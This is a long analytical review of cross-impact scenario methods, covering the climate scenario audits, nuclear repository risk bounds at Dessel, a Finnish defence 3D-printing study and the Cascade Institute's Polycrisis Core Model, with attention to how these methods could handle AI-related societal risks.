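### The 1.5 million combinations

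While the debate over the SRES went on, climate researchers were planning its replacement, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They wanted five types of future, sorted by how hard it would be for each world to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to cope with the warming. This time Schweizer and a colleague applied CIB while the storylines could still be changed.

They first asked 74 specialists which factors mattered most, and 25 answered in time. Income per person ranked first, chosen by 84%. The final list had 13 factors, including population, extreme poverty, water scarcity, the carbon intensity of energy, the quality of governance and the capacity for innovation. Education fell just short of the threshold, but they kept it because it had come up so often at a workshop. Each factor could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations.

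Nineteen experts made the 1,404 judgements needed to fill in the matrix, each in their own field, and none made more than 216. Those who attended the workshop finished 108 in an hour or less, which is about half a minute each for questions such as how declining governance quality affects global innovation for the rest of the century. The instructions told the experts to answer as if they knew nothing about the other factors. This keeps the scores comparable, but it rules out answers that would reveal two failures that are dangerous only in combination.

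Because the experts overlapped, the two researchers could build one matrix for panel A and another for panel B, and run every calculation on both. Few cross-impact studies do this. The researchers kept the 1,000 best combinations for each panel, fewer than one in a thousand of the total. These had inconsistency scores between 0 and 9, while the worst combinations scored 93 or more.

In panel A's results, 850 of the 1,000 were worlds in which cutting emissions and coping with warming were both easy, both middling or both hard. The two mixed types shared the remaining 150. Four findings bear on the audit or on the search for joint outcomes:

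- Energy was carbon-intensive both in worlds that would cope badly with warming and in worlds that would cope well. The IPCC had given a separate carbon-heavy group only to the rich, globalised A1, so this supports the complaint that the SRES had confined such futures too narrowly.
- Wherever coping with warming was hard, governance was poor, and both panels agreed on this. Poor governance held back farming, schooling and incomes, and each of these did further harm.
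- Panel A's judgements produced an odd world with plenty of innovation, clean energy, bad government and only middling progress against poverty. Panel B's did not support the same reading of innovation.
- For the type with high emissions and easy adaptation, the calculation offered no particular reason why population or the quality of governance should be high.

The governance result resembles Bales's idea that a society's capacity to respond affects every other harm, and it came from experts who had no such theory to defend. However, the scoring method produced part of the result. The researchers measured how hard it would be to cope with warming by averaging seven factors, including governance, so moving governance from good to bad raised the measure by 2 points out of 21 even if governance affected nothing else. That is too little to move a world from the easy end of the scale to the hard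 end, so most of the pattern must come from the links between factors. Leaving governance out of the average would have been a cleaner test.

The official version of SSP5 combines heavy fossil fuel use with fast technological progress, but in the CIB results, the carbon-heavy energy in the type that became SSP5 went with *low* innovation. The official storyline underlies SSP5-8.5, the scenario that modellers now call implausible. CIB can't be said to have predicted this, since the researchers treated the type as little more than a leftover category. They also reported that different weights, or different decisions about which factors counted towards which difficulty, could move many combinations from one type to another.

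### How objective is a matrix?

Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) make a broader, philosophical case for the method in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*. They argue that climate projections have a subjective basis because small groups of people write the underlying storylines by intuition. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than the traditional approach. They reject the criticism that some of these meanings don't suit scenarios, arguing that all seven do because the climate exists independently of what anyone thinks about it.

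The reply is insufficient. The climate's response to a given amount of carbon dioxide does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the amount people emit depends on choices that they may make differently after reading the scenarios.

The practical argument for CIB is stronger. Anyone who doubts a CIB result can find the score responsible, change it and rerun the calculation, whereas a critic of a storyline can only say that it seems implausible. Lloyd and Schweizer concede that this level of detail takes a lot of work to achieve.

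In *Telling better stories* (2012), the scenario researcher Eric Kemp-Benedict supported the 2012 audit and wanted CIB in the next round of climate scenarios. But he also gave the clearest statement of the main objection, that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table influence the results. This is true of many foresight methods, but in CIB "it is masked by the formalism". A list of the 1,000 best combinations out of 1.5 million looks like a measurement, so readers are less likely to recognize it as somebody's opinion than they would a storyline.

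*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collects the strengths and difficulties that users of CIB have reported in 13 publications. One difficulty is that a score the panel agreed on may only reflect a majority vote or the view of its highest-status member. The consistency test may also rule out futures that were worth discussing. And most analyses have room for only 10 to 20 descriptors, so the analyst leaves out things that matter.

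One cited strength of CIB is that in three comparisons, including the audit of the SRES, it regularly produced futures that intuitive methods had overlooked. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that lists every combination will always include something that four storylines leave out. It would mean more if outside specialists, shown the additional futures without knowing where they came from, judged that policymakers should have seen them. Nobody seems to have tried this with the carbon-heavy scenarios, although the long dispute over RCP8.5 amounts to a version of it.

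The list of descriptors also limits which futures a ranking can include. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Future scenarios* (2026) reports on a paper whose lead author, Laura Pereira, complains that global scenarios address "how to fix the future without really changing the present". They assume existing economic systems and forms of government. If Pereira is right, a CIB audit of those scenarios would recombine the same assumptions and find nothing wrong with them.

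### No official AI scenarios to audit

AI has no counterpart to the SRES, a set of futures that one official body approved and thousands of studies use as a common starting point. Schweizer and Kriegler could say that carbon-heavy futures were under-represented only because the IPCC had published a set to compare against. Energy researchers can still make this kind of comparison, and Song, Zhang and Lu's *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* recently applied a similar check to energy scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality. For AI-assisted fraud and failing trust, an analyst can list consistent scenarios but can't show that anyone had overlooked them.

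The later test would also be harder to repeat. Governments and researchers add up carbon emissions every year in tonnes, so it took only about a decade to see that the world was leaving the highest path. Public trust and a government's capacity to cope have no such unit. The overlooked danger in the SRES was also simple, too much of a single pollutant, so the audit is poor evidence that CIB can find disasters caused by several modest failures together. The governance result is closer to that, though its measure already included governance.

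The missing baseline is the easiest of these problems to fix. Before anyone sees a matrix, a panel could follow the IPCC's example and write four or five storylines, in this case about AI and society, and give them to someone outside the project. After the panel scored the influences, any highly consistent scenario that resembled none of the storylines might be something it had overlooked, and the panel could debate whether that scenario deserved attention. The storylines would need to come first because people who have just scored 1,404 influences will tend to write stories that agree with their scores.

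## Nuclear waste and the demand for estimates that are not too low

Climate researchers valued CIB because it turned up futures that a panel had left out, but a regulator judging whether a nuclear waste repository is safe needs a figure for the total risk. Overestimating the risk makes the operator waste money on precautions, but people may receive unexpected doses of radiation if the figure is too low. Regulators therefore ask for a *conservative estimate*, which may be too high but should not be too low.

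Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that cross-impact methods without probabilities are unsafe for this purpose. They focus on CIB because it is prominent and climate researchers had recently adopted it.

### The risk in the discarded scenarios

The total risk is a sum over all scenarios:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | s) × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and P(harm | s) is the chance of harm if that scenario happens. For a repository, harm could mean a radiation dose above the safety limit. If an analyst leaves out scenarios, the sum is too low unless the other terms go up to compensate.

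CIB leaves out nearly all possible scenarios. In the 2006 paper that introduced the method, one example has four descriptors with three states each and one with four, which makes 324 scenarios, and only three of them are consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that those three have a combined probability of 60% and each carry a 1% chance of harm, while the other 321 share the remaining 40% and each carry a 5% chance. The consistent scenarios then contribute 0.6 percentage points of risk and the rest contribute 2, so an analyst who counted only the consistent ones would report less than a quarter of the true risk. CIB can't show whether the real figures look like this, because it doesn't assign probabilities to scenarios.

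The list of consistent scenarios can be empty. Salo and colleagues construct a matrix with two factors, one with states a, b and c and the other with x, y and z. Each of the nine scenarios contains a state that scores lower than another state of the same factor. For example, a and y are inconsistent because y has an impact of −3 on a and +3 on c.

The scores in that matrix follow no pattern, so careless answers might explain why it has no consistent scenario. None of the second matrix's 27 scenarios is consistent either, even though its scores do follow a pattern. Its three factors have states that run from low to high, and the scores rise or fall steadily along each scale, as they might if one factor were temperature. In one scenario, the chosen state of the third factor has a sum of −4, while another state of that factor has +2.

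The paper grants that the judgements may be to blame for an empty list. But CIB collects every score before it tests any scenario, so a panel discovers the problem only at the end. The paper concedes that CIB does little harm when the stakes are low or the aim is for managers to learn. Even in safety work, CIB need not understate the risk, provided the analyst deliberately adds the dangerous scenarios and makes an allowance for all the others. But the paper objects that the analyst has no theory for judging whether the allowance is large enough.

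### What near-consistent scenarios and cycles add

Salo and colleagues are only partly right to describe the consistency test as a yes-or-no criterion. Weimer-Jehle's 2009 paper defines an inconsistency score, and analysts can report scenarios that narrowly fail. Weimer-Jehle's textbook discusses what to do when a matrix yields too few scenarios, and it relates the threshold for a significant inconsistency to the number of descriptors. In the nine-scenario matrix, the combination of b and z fails by one point and the combination of a and y fails by six, so an analyst with a threshold of 1 would keep b and z. The climate researchers similarly kept their 1,000 best combinations, with scores of up to 9.

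Analysts can report cycles too. Every starting scenario ends in a consistent scenario or a cycle, so a matrix with no consistent scenario must have at least one cycle. In the nine-scenario matrix, a favours y, y favours c, c favours x, x favours b, b favours z, and z favours a again. A cycle can be informative to a client, because two factors may in fact keep changing in response to each other, as government regulation and growth in plastics did in the worked example.

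This answers the objection that CIB can return no scenarios, but not the objection about total risk, because nobody has a rule for converting an inconsistency score into a probability. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 adds scenarios to the list, but the analyst still can't tell whether the omitted ones carry a hundredth of the risk or half of it.

A scenario doesn't have to be consistent to cause harm, either. A banking system or a public health service can fail permanently during a temporary crisis, even though CIB would discard that crisis as inconsistent.

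Among the methods without probabilities, Salo and colleagues prefer the one that Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) describe in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*. This method keeps only the most consistent combinations, then picks the smallest group in which every state of every factor appears at least once. It was first applied to scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency.

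Requiring each state of each factor to appear in at least one scenario guards against a list of near-identical futures, but it can miss combinations of states. For example, suppose fraud can be high or low and trust can be adequate or low. One scenario with high fraud and adequate trust and another with low fraud and low trust cover all four states, but neither combines high fraud with low trust.

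### A cross-impact as a ratio

Salo and colleagues want to keep the cross-impact question but give the answer a meaning in probability. They ask how many times more likely one outcome becomes if we know that another has occurred:

C = P(A | B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

In the commuter's diary, rain makes a late train 2.5 times as likely (50% compared with 20%). A ratio of 1 means the two events are independent, and a ratio below 1 means each makes the other less likely.

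The ratio is the same in both directions, so rain is also 2.5 times as likely when the train is late. An expert therefore answers half as many questions. Ten descriptors with five states each need 1,125 ratios instead of 2,250 scores.

The answers must also be consistent with one another, which is easy to check. The ratios for rainy and dry days must average 1 when weighted by how common those days are. If rain multiplies the chance of a late train by 2.5 and it rains on 30% of days, the ratio for dry days has to be (1 − 0.3 × 2.5) / 0.7, or about 0.36. An expert who says the train is late more often than usual in the rain but as often as usual on dry days has made a mistake.

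The ratio also has a ceiling, which is 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities. For rain and late trains, the ceiling is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. For rare events, this ceiling is far less restrictive than the one in Gordon and Hayward's quadratic formula, which could never double a probability. An event's probability can rise from 1% to 50%, a ratio of 50, if the event that raises it has a probability of at most 2%.

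However, a symmetrical ratio can't record which event causes which. Gordon's two answers about plastics and regulation would become ratios of 1.5 and about 0.67, which are contradictory answers to a single question. An expert who believes both has to combine the two effects mentally and give one number, which leaves out the causal information a government could act on.

### From answers to bounds

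Most 1970s methods turned the experts' answers into a single set of scenario probabilities. SMIC-74, for example, picked one of the many sets that fitted those answers equally well. Salo and colleagues keep all the sets that fit and report the extremes.

The unknowns are the probabilities of all the scenarios, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Experts may answer with ranges, such as "between two and four times as likely", and each answer rules out some sets of probabilities. A program then searches the remaining sets for the ones with the highest and lowest total risk. The search is difficult because a ratio divides by the product of two unknown probabilities, but commercial software can handle problems of moderate size.

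The system counts as safe if even the highest possible risk is tolerable, and as unsafe if even the lowest is intolerable. Otherwise the analysts collect more information.

The same search keeps each expert's answers consistent. Before each new question, the program works out the lowest and highest answers that fit what the expert has already said, so a contradiction shows immediately. The drawback is that this favors early answers. If an expert gets the third question wrong, the program may reject a correct answer to the thirtieth, and the expert, who sees only the permitted range, may assume that the later answer was the mistake. The paper's remedy is to let the expert revise or drop the latest statement, which in this case is the correct one.

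The method also needs an estimate of harm for every scenario. Engineers can often calculate harm from a physical model, but nobody has such a model for a country with failing trust and rising fraud. The paper suggests some ways to work without one. If harm depends mostly on two or three factors, experts can judge it for combinations of those factors alone. Analysts can also ask how bad the scenarios would have to be for the total risk to reach the limit.

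One by-product is a test for proposed descriptors. A new descriptor adds nothing if its state does not change the chance of harm in any scenario, or if an existing descriptor already determines its state. The test helps a panel reject suggestions but does not generate them.

### Three failures and the question nobody asked

An invented case shows what the search does. Suppose that frequent AI-assisted attacks, low public trust and an overloaded government each have a 10% chance over some period, rising to 50% if any one of the others has happened. Every ratio is then 5, and each pair occurs together in 5 of 100 possible futures.

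Let t be the number of those futures in which all three happen. Attacks and low trust coincide in 5 futures, so t can't be more than 5. Attacks happen in 10 futures, of which 5 include low trust and 5 include an overloaded government. If these two groups don't overlap at all, t is 0 and every attack comes with exactly one other failure. If they overlap completely, t is 5 and an attack comes either alone or with both of the others. The answers allow anything in between:

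| Futures out of 100 | Lowest chance of all three | Highest chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 85 | 80 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 15 |
| Exactly two | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 5 |

The probability that all three failures occur is between 0 and 0.05. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so multiplying the separate risks could underestimate it by a factor of 50. Multiplying could also overestimate it, because the probability of all three can be 0 even when every pair is strongly linked.

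Suppose one failure does 1 unit of harm, two do 3, and all three do 100 because nothing is left to absorb the shock. The expected harm is 0.45 units at the low end (0.15 × 3) and 5.15 at the high end (0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 100). Under independence it would be about 0.42. A conservative estimate is 5.15, more than ten times the low end, although the expert's answers are all equally consistent with both.

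The range is wide because pairwise answers don't determine the probability of all three failures, so any method that returns a single number has added an assumption. The next question to ask is how likely the third failure is if the other two have already happened. If the answer is 50%, meaning that the second failure doesn't change the probability of the third once the first has happened, the probability of all three is 2.5%. An answer between 40% and 80% narrows the range to between 2% and 4%.

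This is a better way to find the missing triples than asking about all of them. An analyst can compute the range for each combination that would do serious harm and question the experts only where the range is wide. For some combinations the pairwise answers will be enough, because a triple can never be more likely than its least likely pair.

### The repository at Dessel

Salo and colleagues test their method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. They take nine factors from earlier work on the site: earthquakes, water flow, crack width, two coefficients for how radioactive particles spread and are held back, chemical degradation, the decay of the concrete barrier, the decay of the concrete blocks around the waste, and how easily water passes through the material. Seven factors have two states and two have three, which makes 1,152 scenarios.

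The harm in each scenario is the probability that the radiation dose exceeds a safety threshold, and these probabilities come from two earlier studies. In one scenario, with low water flow, narrow cracks and fast barrier decay, the probability is 67.8%.

The statements about probabilities are ranges. A major earthquake has a chance of between 0.5% and 0.88%, and wide cracks have a chance of between 11% and 19%. If a major earthquake happens, fast decay of the barrier becomes between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. If the cracks are wide, medium permeability becomes between 2.6 and 4 times as likely. The program then computed the highest total risk in three steps, each adding information to the last:

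| Information used | Highest chance of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the single states | 0.576 |
| Ratios for three linked pairs of factors | 0.571 |
| Near-independence of six factors | 0.427 |

The ratios hardly lowered the figure. Almost all of the improvement came from the last step, which adds the statement that six of the factors are practically independent, with every ratio between 0.995 and 1.005. This sets very tight limits on 15 pairs of factors. Before this step, the constraints allowed the riskiest states of those six factors to occur together nearly always, so the program, which calculates the worst case, used that arrangement.

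Near-independence is defensible for a repository, since an earthquake is unlikely to change how strongly concrete holds back radioactive particles. But in this example the analysts took that assumption from an existing model, in which no arrow connects those factors, and didn't ask anyone to judge it, although it was the most influential statement. For AI failures and social strains, independence is what is in dispute. A team that finds its upper bound uncomfortably high will be tempted to lower it by assuming near-independence.

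The example also falls short of the paper's own standard, which is that a conservative estimate requires an upper bound on the harm in each scenario. For Dessel, the paper instead averages an earlier estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound. The ranges for the single states leave out the most extreme 5% of sampled values at each end, so the true maximum could be higher than 0.576. The paper reports no lower bounds, although the method produces them, so readers can't tell how wide the ranges were. Salo and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and say that they don't indicate whether the repository is safe.

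No expert answered the ratio question either. The ranges came from sampling the existing model, so the study shows that the calculation works but not whether people can supply its inputs. The paper does point out an advantage of ratios. Unlike a CIB score of +2, a ratio describes frequencies, so researchers could go back to old cross-impact studies and check how often the outcomes matched.

### A single best fit for the Finnish Defence Forces

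Two members of the same group, Roponen and Salo (2023), later took the opposite approach to contradictions in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*. They accept that experts will contradict themselves and look for the set of scenario probabilities that best fits the answers. They keep the probabilities of single states exactly as the experts gave them and minimise the squared differences for pairs of states.

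Their program adds one factor at a time, starting with the probabilities for the first factor, then finding the best-fitting probabilities for the second given the first, for the third given both, and so on. Fitting all the scenarios at once exhausted their workstations' memory when there were tens of thousands of them.

Experts can also declare a pair of factors irrelevant, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other once certain other factors are known. In the paper's invented island nation, knowing the amount of nuclear power doesn't help predict the amount of energy storage once you know how much wind and solar power there is. Declaring pairs irrelevant shortens the questionnaire and the calculation.

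The Finnish Defence Forces wanted to know what 3D printing might do for them by 2035. After a literature review and interviews, a panel from the military and the research community met online for four hours and chose 11 factors with three states each. Three factors concern the global industry, four concern Finland and four concern the armed forces. These combine into 177,147 scenarios, and the program calculated the probabilities of all of them in 3.9 seconds on a laptop.

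To save time, the experts scored the links from −3 to +3, and the program translated the scores into ratios of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1½, 2 and 3. Some answers were impossible. In one row, steady growth of the global industry made one outcome for printing costs more likely and none less likely, so the probabilities added up to more than 1. The program fitted these answers anyway, and it can list those that deviate most from the result so that the experts can reconsider them.

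The translation brings back an old limitation: with a top ratio of 3, a single answer can't raise the probability of a 1% event above 3%. The links between the three failures in the invented case have a ratio of 5, which is above the scale's maximum. Ratios themselves have no such limit, so an analyst looking for disasters should ask for ratios directly or use a longer scale.

The results are clearest for the seven factors outside the military's control. The most likely combination, in which every factor takes its middle state, has a probability of 8.62%. Multiplying the experts' separate probabilities gives only about 1.2%. In a pessimistic combination, the industry shrinks at home and abroad, printing improves slowly, few people graduate with the relevant skills and nobody agrees on standards. This combination has a probability of 2.28%, about 20 times the 0.11% that multiplication gives.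 The experts did not estimate these combined probabilities directly. Counting the links between the factors turns a combination that looks very unlikely into a serious possibility, which is the effect this kind of method is designed to find.

The study also led to practical advice. The armed forces would have to train people to print spare parts, because printed parts will probably matter in a crisis but not in peacetime, so the skills won't develop by themselves. Roponen and Salo also recommend building a library of digital models soon, because the probability of printed parts playing a significant role was practically zero if the military had few models to print from. That figure is somewhat suspect. The lowest possible score only cuts a probability to a third, so "practically zero" can't have come directly from an expert's score for a single pair. The fitting produced it, and the paper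 doesn't explain how.

The two decimal places in 8.62% imply more precision than the answers support. Eleven factors with three states each have at most 495 ratios but 177,147 scenario probabilities, so many sets of probabilities fit the answers equally well. The program starts with equal probabilities and ends near the most even spread that the answers allow. For the three failures above, choosing the set closest to an even spread, by the measure the paper gives, puts the chance of all three at 5%, the top of the range. Maximising entropy, another common way to spread probability evenly, gives about 3.7%. The first rule is cautious in this case, but it could choose the bottom of the range if the failures were common.

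In a test in the paper's appendix, Roponen and Salo generated ten random sets of probabilities for eight factors, calculated the ratios for all the pairs, and had the program reconstruct the originals from those ratios alone. The program matched each factor's probabilities and every ratio exactly, but the reconstructed sets otherwise bore no resemblance to the originals, because everything that depended on three or more factors was lost. Random numbers are a worst case, as the paper says, and real systems have more structure. Still, a team could reproduce all of its experts' answers and be badly wrong about the combinations.

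The paper also describes how to find, among the sets that fit equally well, the one that makes a chosen scenario most likely. Using this method would have turned 8.62% into a range, as in the repository study, but the paper reports only single figures for the Defence Forces.

In 2035 researchers can at least compare the forecasts with what happened, because the panel defined many of the states in numbers, such as printing costs that fall by between 50% and 90%, and the data are in a spreadsheet published with the paper. Most of the studies from the 1970s cannot be checked this way.

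## A model of eleven global systems in 2040

The Cascade Institute has applied cross-impact balance to the whole world, whereas the Finnish panel considered one technology in one country. This appears to be the largest use of the method on interacting social strains. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, August 2025) gives the results of version 2.5. One of its eight authors, Vanessa Schweizer, had audited the IPCC's scenarios. Thomas Homer-Dixon, the political scientist who founded the Institute, presented version 3.0 in April 2026 and newer results that August.

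The team wanted a method between equations and storytelling. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, uses differential equations, which need precise figures. Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, argues that such models neglect social processes because experts mostly have only rough expectations about how one development tends to lead to another. CIB can add up these expectations.

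### Who filled in the matrix

The model divides the world into eleven systems. The team also gave each state a wellbeing score from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). These scores are only for charts and don't affect the calculation.

| System | States, with wellbeing scores |
|---|---|
| Polity type | democracy, either strong (4) or illiberal (3); autocracy, either strong or weak (2 each); "nonocracy", the absence of a central state (0) |
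| World order | thick global governance (4), multilateral rules-based order (3), consolidated blocs (2), multipolarity (1), international fragmentation (0) |
| Conflict and security | low violence (4), widespread non-state violence (1), civil or proxy war (1), international war (1), great power war (0) |
| Economy | guided growth (4), laissez-faire growth (2), managed contraction (2), low growth (1), unmanaged failure (0) |
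| Inequality | low both within and between countries (4), high only within (2), high only between (2), high in both (0) |
| Information technology | managed rollout (4), limited rollout (2), unmanaged rollout (0) |
| Energy | green-tech breakthrough (4), fossil-fuel dependence (2), peak oil and gas (1), low-carbon contraction (0) |
| Climate | warming by 2100 of under 2.5°C (4), 2.5–4°C (2), over 4°C (0) |
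| Health | low (4), medium (2) or high (0) burden of disease |
| Food | agri-tech breakthrough (4), status-quo industrial production (2), agro-ecological production (2), variable regional production (1), failed industrial production (0) |
| Transport | fit for the future (4), fit for now (2), fragmented and failing (0) |

Choosing one state for each system gives 4,050,000 scenarios. The matrix has 1,832 cells, and the team counts each as a judgement. Only 1,382 of these are free choices, because a state's scores for another system must add up to zero, so the last score in each group follows from the others.

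The team assigned the scores itself in spring 2025, after 18 months of preparation, using data, published studies and other expert knowledge. The page for the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* lists the doctorates of six members: four in international relations or global governance, one in neuroscience, one in geography and environmental management, and none in economics or computing. By contrast, the 19 experts who scored the climate matrix formed two panels and scored only within their own fields.

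The team responds to this objection by documenting its scores. The August 2025 synopsis prints the whole matrix, and *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar by Homer-Dixon, mentions 200 pages of supporting research, or about nine scores per page. In April 2026 Homer-Dixon was still promising to publish the justifications. Publishing them would let critics dispute particular scores, an advantage over a storyline, but it wouldn't replace scoring by a second panel.

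The scores use the usual scale of −3 to +3, but they record the team's confidence in an influence rather than its strength. The team gave +3 to the influence of nonocracy on international fragmentation because it was highly confident that widespread state failure would break up the world order. A slight influence can therefore score higher than a devastating one if the team is more confident in it. A score of 0 can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. This last meaning is a problem for any new technology. If the team had no idea how unmanaged AI would affect world order, the calculation would treat it as having no effect.

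### Ten bad futures and one good one

The software tested every combination and found 11 consistent scenarios. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call nine of them "Illiberal Decline", and the table groups these by similarity. They call the tenth, a general collapse, "Mad Max". The eleventh, the only good one, is the "Hope attractor". They use "attractor" to mean a consistent scenario that others drift towards.

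| Future | Consistent scenarios | Politics | Violence | Information technology | Starting scenarios that end there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in blocs | 2 | illiberal democracy | civil or proxy war | unmanaged | 1,490,084 |
| Decline in a fragmented world | 2 | illiberal democracy | civil or proxy war | unmanaged | 1,198,741 |
| Decline with failing transport | 3 | illiberal democracy | three different kinds | limited | 178,868 |
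| Decline in warring blocs | 2 | illiberal democracy or strong autocracy | international war | managed | 171,598 |
| Mad Max | 1 | nonocracy | widespread non-state violence | limited | 539,844 |
| Hope | 1 | strong democracy | low | managed | 11,118 |

The nine scenarios of decline fall into four groups, each of which is really one future. Scenarios in the same group differ in only one system, such as the amount of warming. Because the other ten systems are in the same states, they affect that system in the same way, so two of its states can both be consistent only if their sums are exactly equal. The software then lists both. Counting these ties separately makes the results look more lopsided, with ten bad futures to one good one instead of five to one.

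Three-quarters of all starting scenarios end in some form of decline, 13% end in Mad Max and 0.3% end in Hope. The remaining 11%, about 460,000 scenarios, must end in cycles, which the synopsis doesn't discuss.

Nobody can check the overall picture yet, but one part looks doubtful. Two of the 11 scenarios, which together account for 27% of the starts, have more than 4°C of warming. The highest of the climate researchers' new scenarios reaches only about 3.5°C. Warming could be higher if the climate is more sensitive than expected, but in the team's matrix more than 4°C is a stable outcome of fairly ordinary stagnation.

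### What would lead out of a bad future

Homer-Dixon names one system as essential. According to the account of the webinar, the analysis found no route to Hope without democratic government.

The list of consistent scenarios can't establish this. Hope is the only one of the 11 scenarios with strong democracy, but it is also the only one with guided growth, with little disease, or with transport fit for the future. In nine of the eleven systems, Hope has a state that no bad scenario shares, so the same reasoning would make good transport as indispensable as democracy. The claim has to rest on the routes, which depend on how much influence the team gave to the type of government. The team, mostly political scientists, may have been right to give it a great deal, or may have overrated its own subject. As the worked example showed, overrating one descriptor's influence on all the others can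 change the basins.

In *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*, Homer-Dixon (2026) placed today's world in the model and calculated that, without intervention, it would drift to a scenario called "Deterioration", the end point for about 1.8 million starting scenarios. Homer-Dixon proposes that governments and others push the world into one of the roughly 67,000 scenarios in Hope's basin by 2040, after which the causal links in the matrix would lead it to Hope.

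In version 3.0, one scenario in that basin was only four steps from the present, two in material systems and two in social ones. A step is a move between neighbouring states, so cutting the burden of disease from high to low takes two steps. But steps don't measure difficulty. Moving transport from "fit for now" to "fit for the future" counts as one step, as does lowering warming from the middle band to below 2.5°C.

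If no scenario in Hope's basin is closer, a world that has taken only one, two or three of the steps is still outside the basin, and in the model it will drift somewhere else. Homer-Dixon therefore emphasised the sequence of steps and the synergies between them. Similarly, in the small example with four descriptors, two repairs were not enough to escape the all-bad scenario.

According to the webinar account, the world is heading for collapse by default because far more scenarios lead to Mad Max than to Hope. This treats the share of scenarios that lead to an outcome as the probability of that outcome. When the team started from today's world, it arrived at Deterioration instead.

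### How much the results move

Homer-Dixon and colleagues give two reasons to trust such a coarse model. They believe that the main forces shaping the future don't depend on small differences in how each mechanism works, and that their scoring errors are generally unbiased and so will tend to cancel out.

Errors in the scores cancel only if they are independent. Each state's sum in a scenario adds ten scores. If each score were off by about one point at random, the sum would typically be off by about three points, but if a shared belief shifted all ten by half a point in the same direction, the sum would be off by five. The authors concede that their values and perceptions influence their judgement and that the team can't reflect all worldviews.

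The belief that good things go together would be enough to cause such a shift. It would tend to produce a "bipolar" result, with one all-good and one all-bad scenario, and Mad Max and Hope look a lot like such a pair. The main exception is the climate, since even Hope has 2.5–4°C of warming. That result is slightly more credible than the rest because it is unwelcome to people looking for good news.

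The sizes of the basins have changed considerably:

| Results | Rule for moving between scenarios | Consistent scenarios | Largest basin | Collapse | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | all misplaced systems move at once | 11 | 1,009,056 | 539,844 | 11,118 |
| April 2026 | only the most misplaced system moves, and only to a permitted state | 11 | 1,674,576 | 688,451 | 51,733 |
| August 2026 | not stated | 10 | about 1,800,000 | 677,000 | about 67,000 |

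At the webinar in November 2025, Homer-Dixon put Hope's basin at about 100,000, nine times the August figure, and acknowledged that the choice of rule affects the outcomes. The newer rule is more realistic, since a health system can't jump from the worst state to the best. But the team also changed some scores, and Hope's total impact score, which doesn't depend on the rule, rose from 81 to 85 between the first two versions. The published totals don't show how much each change contributed to the larger basin.

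The existence of the Hope scenario is a more robust result than its size. In version 2.5, Hope's smallest lead over a rival state was 2 points, compared with 1 for Mad Max and 0 for all nine scenarios of decline. A one-point error in one group of scores would not remove the scenario, but the same error in two groups could. The calculation shows only that Hope is stable if the team's scores are right, which doesn't justify Homer-Dixon's description of it as "neither speculative nor aspirational".

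The only second opinion so far comes from Anthropic's Claude, a language model that the team taught the structure and mathematics of the model and asked to produce its own scores. After eight hours, Claude had a matrix in which 40% of the scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. The matrix produced six consistent scenarios, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope. Agreement within one point is easier to reach than it sounds, since a matrix full of zeros would also be within one point of every −1, 0 and +1. The reappearance of Hope is more interesting, but any judge who shares the belief that good things go together would also reproduce it, and Claude used the systems and states that the team had chosen.

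### Where AI comes in

The model has no separate system for AI, which falls under information technology. That system's three states describe how widely the technology spreads and whether anyone manages the process, but not whether anything goes wrong, so a managed rollout with a serious accident is the same state as one without. AI-assisted fraud, job losses and propaganda would all have to fit under "unmanaged rollout", along with harm from older technology such as social media. The model therefore can't distinguish AI failures from one another or from other technological change. If AI helped engineers design better batteries, that would count instead as a green-tech breakthrough in the energy system.

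Unmanaged rollout of information technology occurs in four of the 11 scenarios in version 2.5, and these four together attract two-thirds of all starts. The influence runs in both directions, so weak governments may be as much a cause of unmanaged rollout as a consequence, which makes the result harder to read as a warning about AI.

Managed rollout occurs in the Hope scenario and in the two scenarios with warring blocs, so in this model managing technology well isn't enough to produce a good future. Information technology and climate are the only systems in which a bad scenario shares Hope's state.

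Limited AI rollout occurs in the Mad Max scenario and in three scenarios of decline, always alongside failing transport, so it looks like a symptom of disorder. The same state would presumably have to describe both a world that deliberately held back AI and one that couldn't keep its networks running.

An analyst could add the missing detail. Adding a system for AI-assisted attacks, with three states, would require 270 more scores, 135 for its influence on the 45 existing states and 135 for their influence on it. The model also has no system for public trust, and adding one of the same size would require as many scores. Bales's argument depends on society's capacity to respond, which the model represents only indirectly, mainly through the type of government.

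### Stresses and triggers

The Cascade Institute's other work is more useful for studying societal stressors. Its *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) presents the stress-trigger-crisis model, and *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) develops the model for financial firms.

In this account, a *stress* is a process that builds up over years or decades and weakens a system's ability to recover. A *trigger* is an event that unfolds in seconds to weeks, usually at an unpredictable time and place. A *crisis* occurs when the two together push a system out of its familiar range of behaviour into a volatile and harmful state. It ends when the system returns to its old equilibrium or settles into a new one. In a forest fire, for example, years of drought are the stress and a lightning strike is the trigger.

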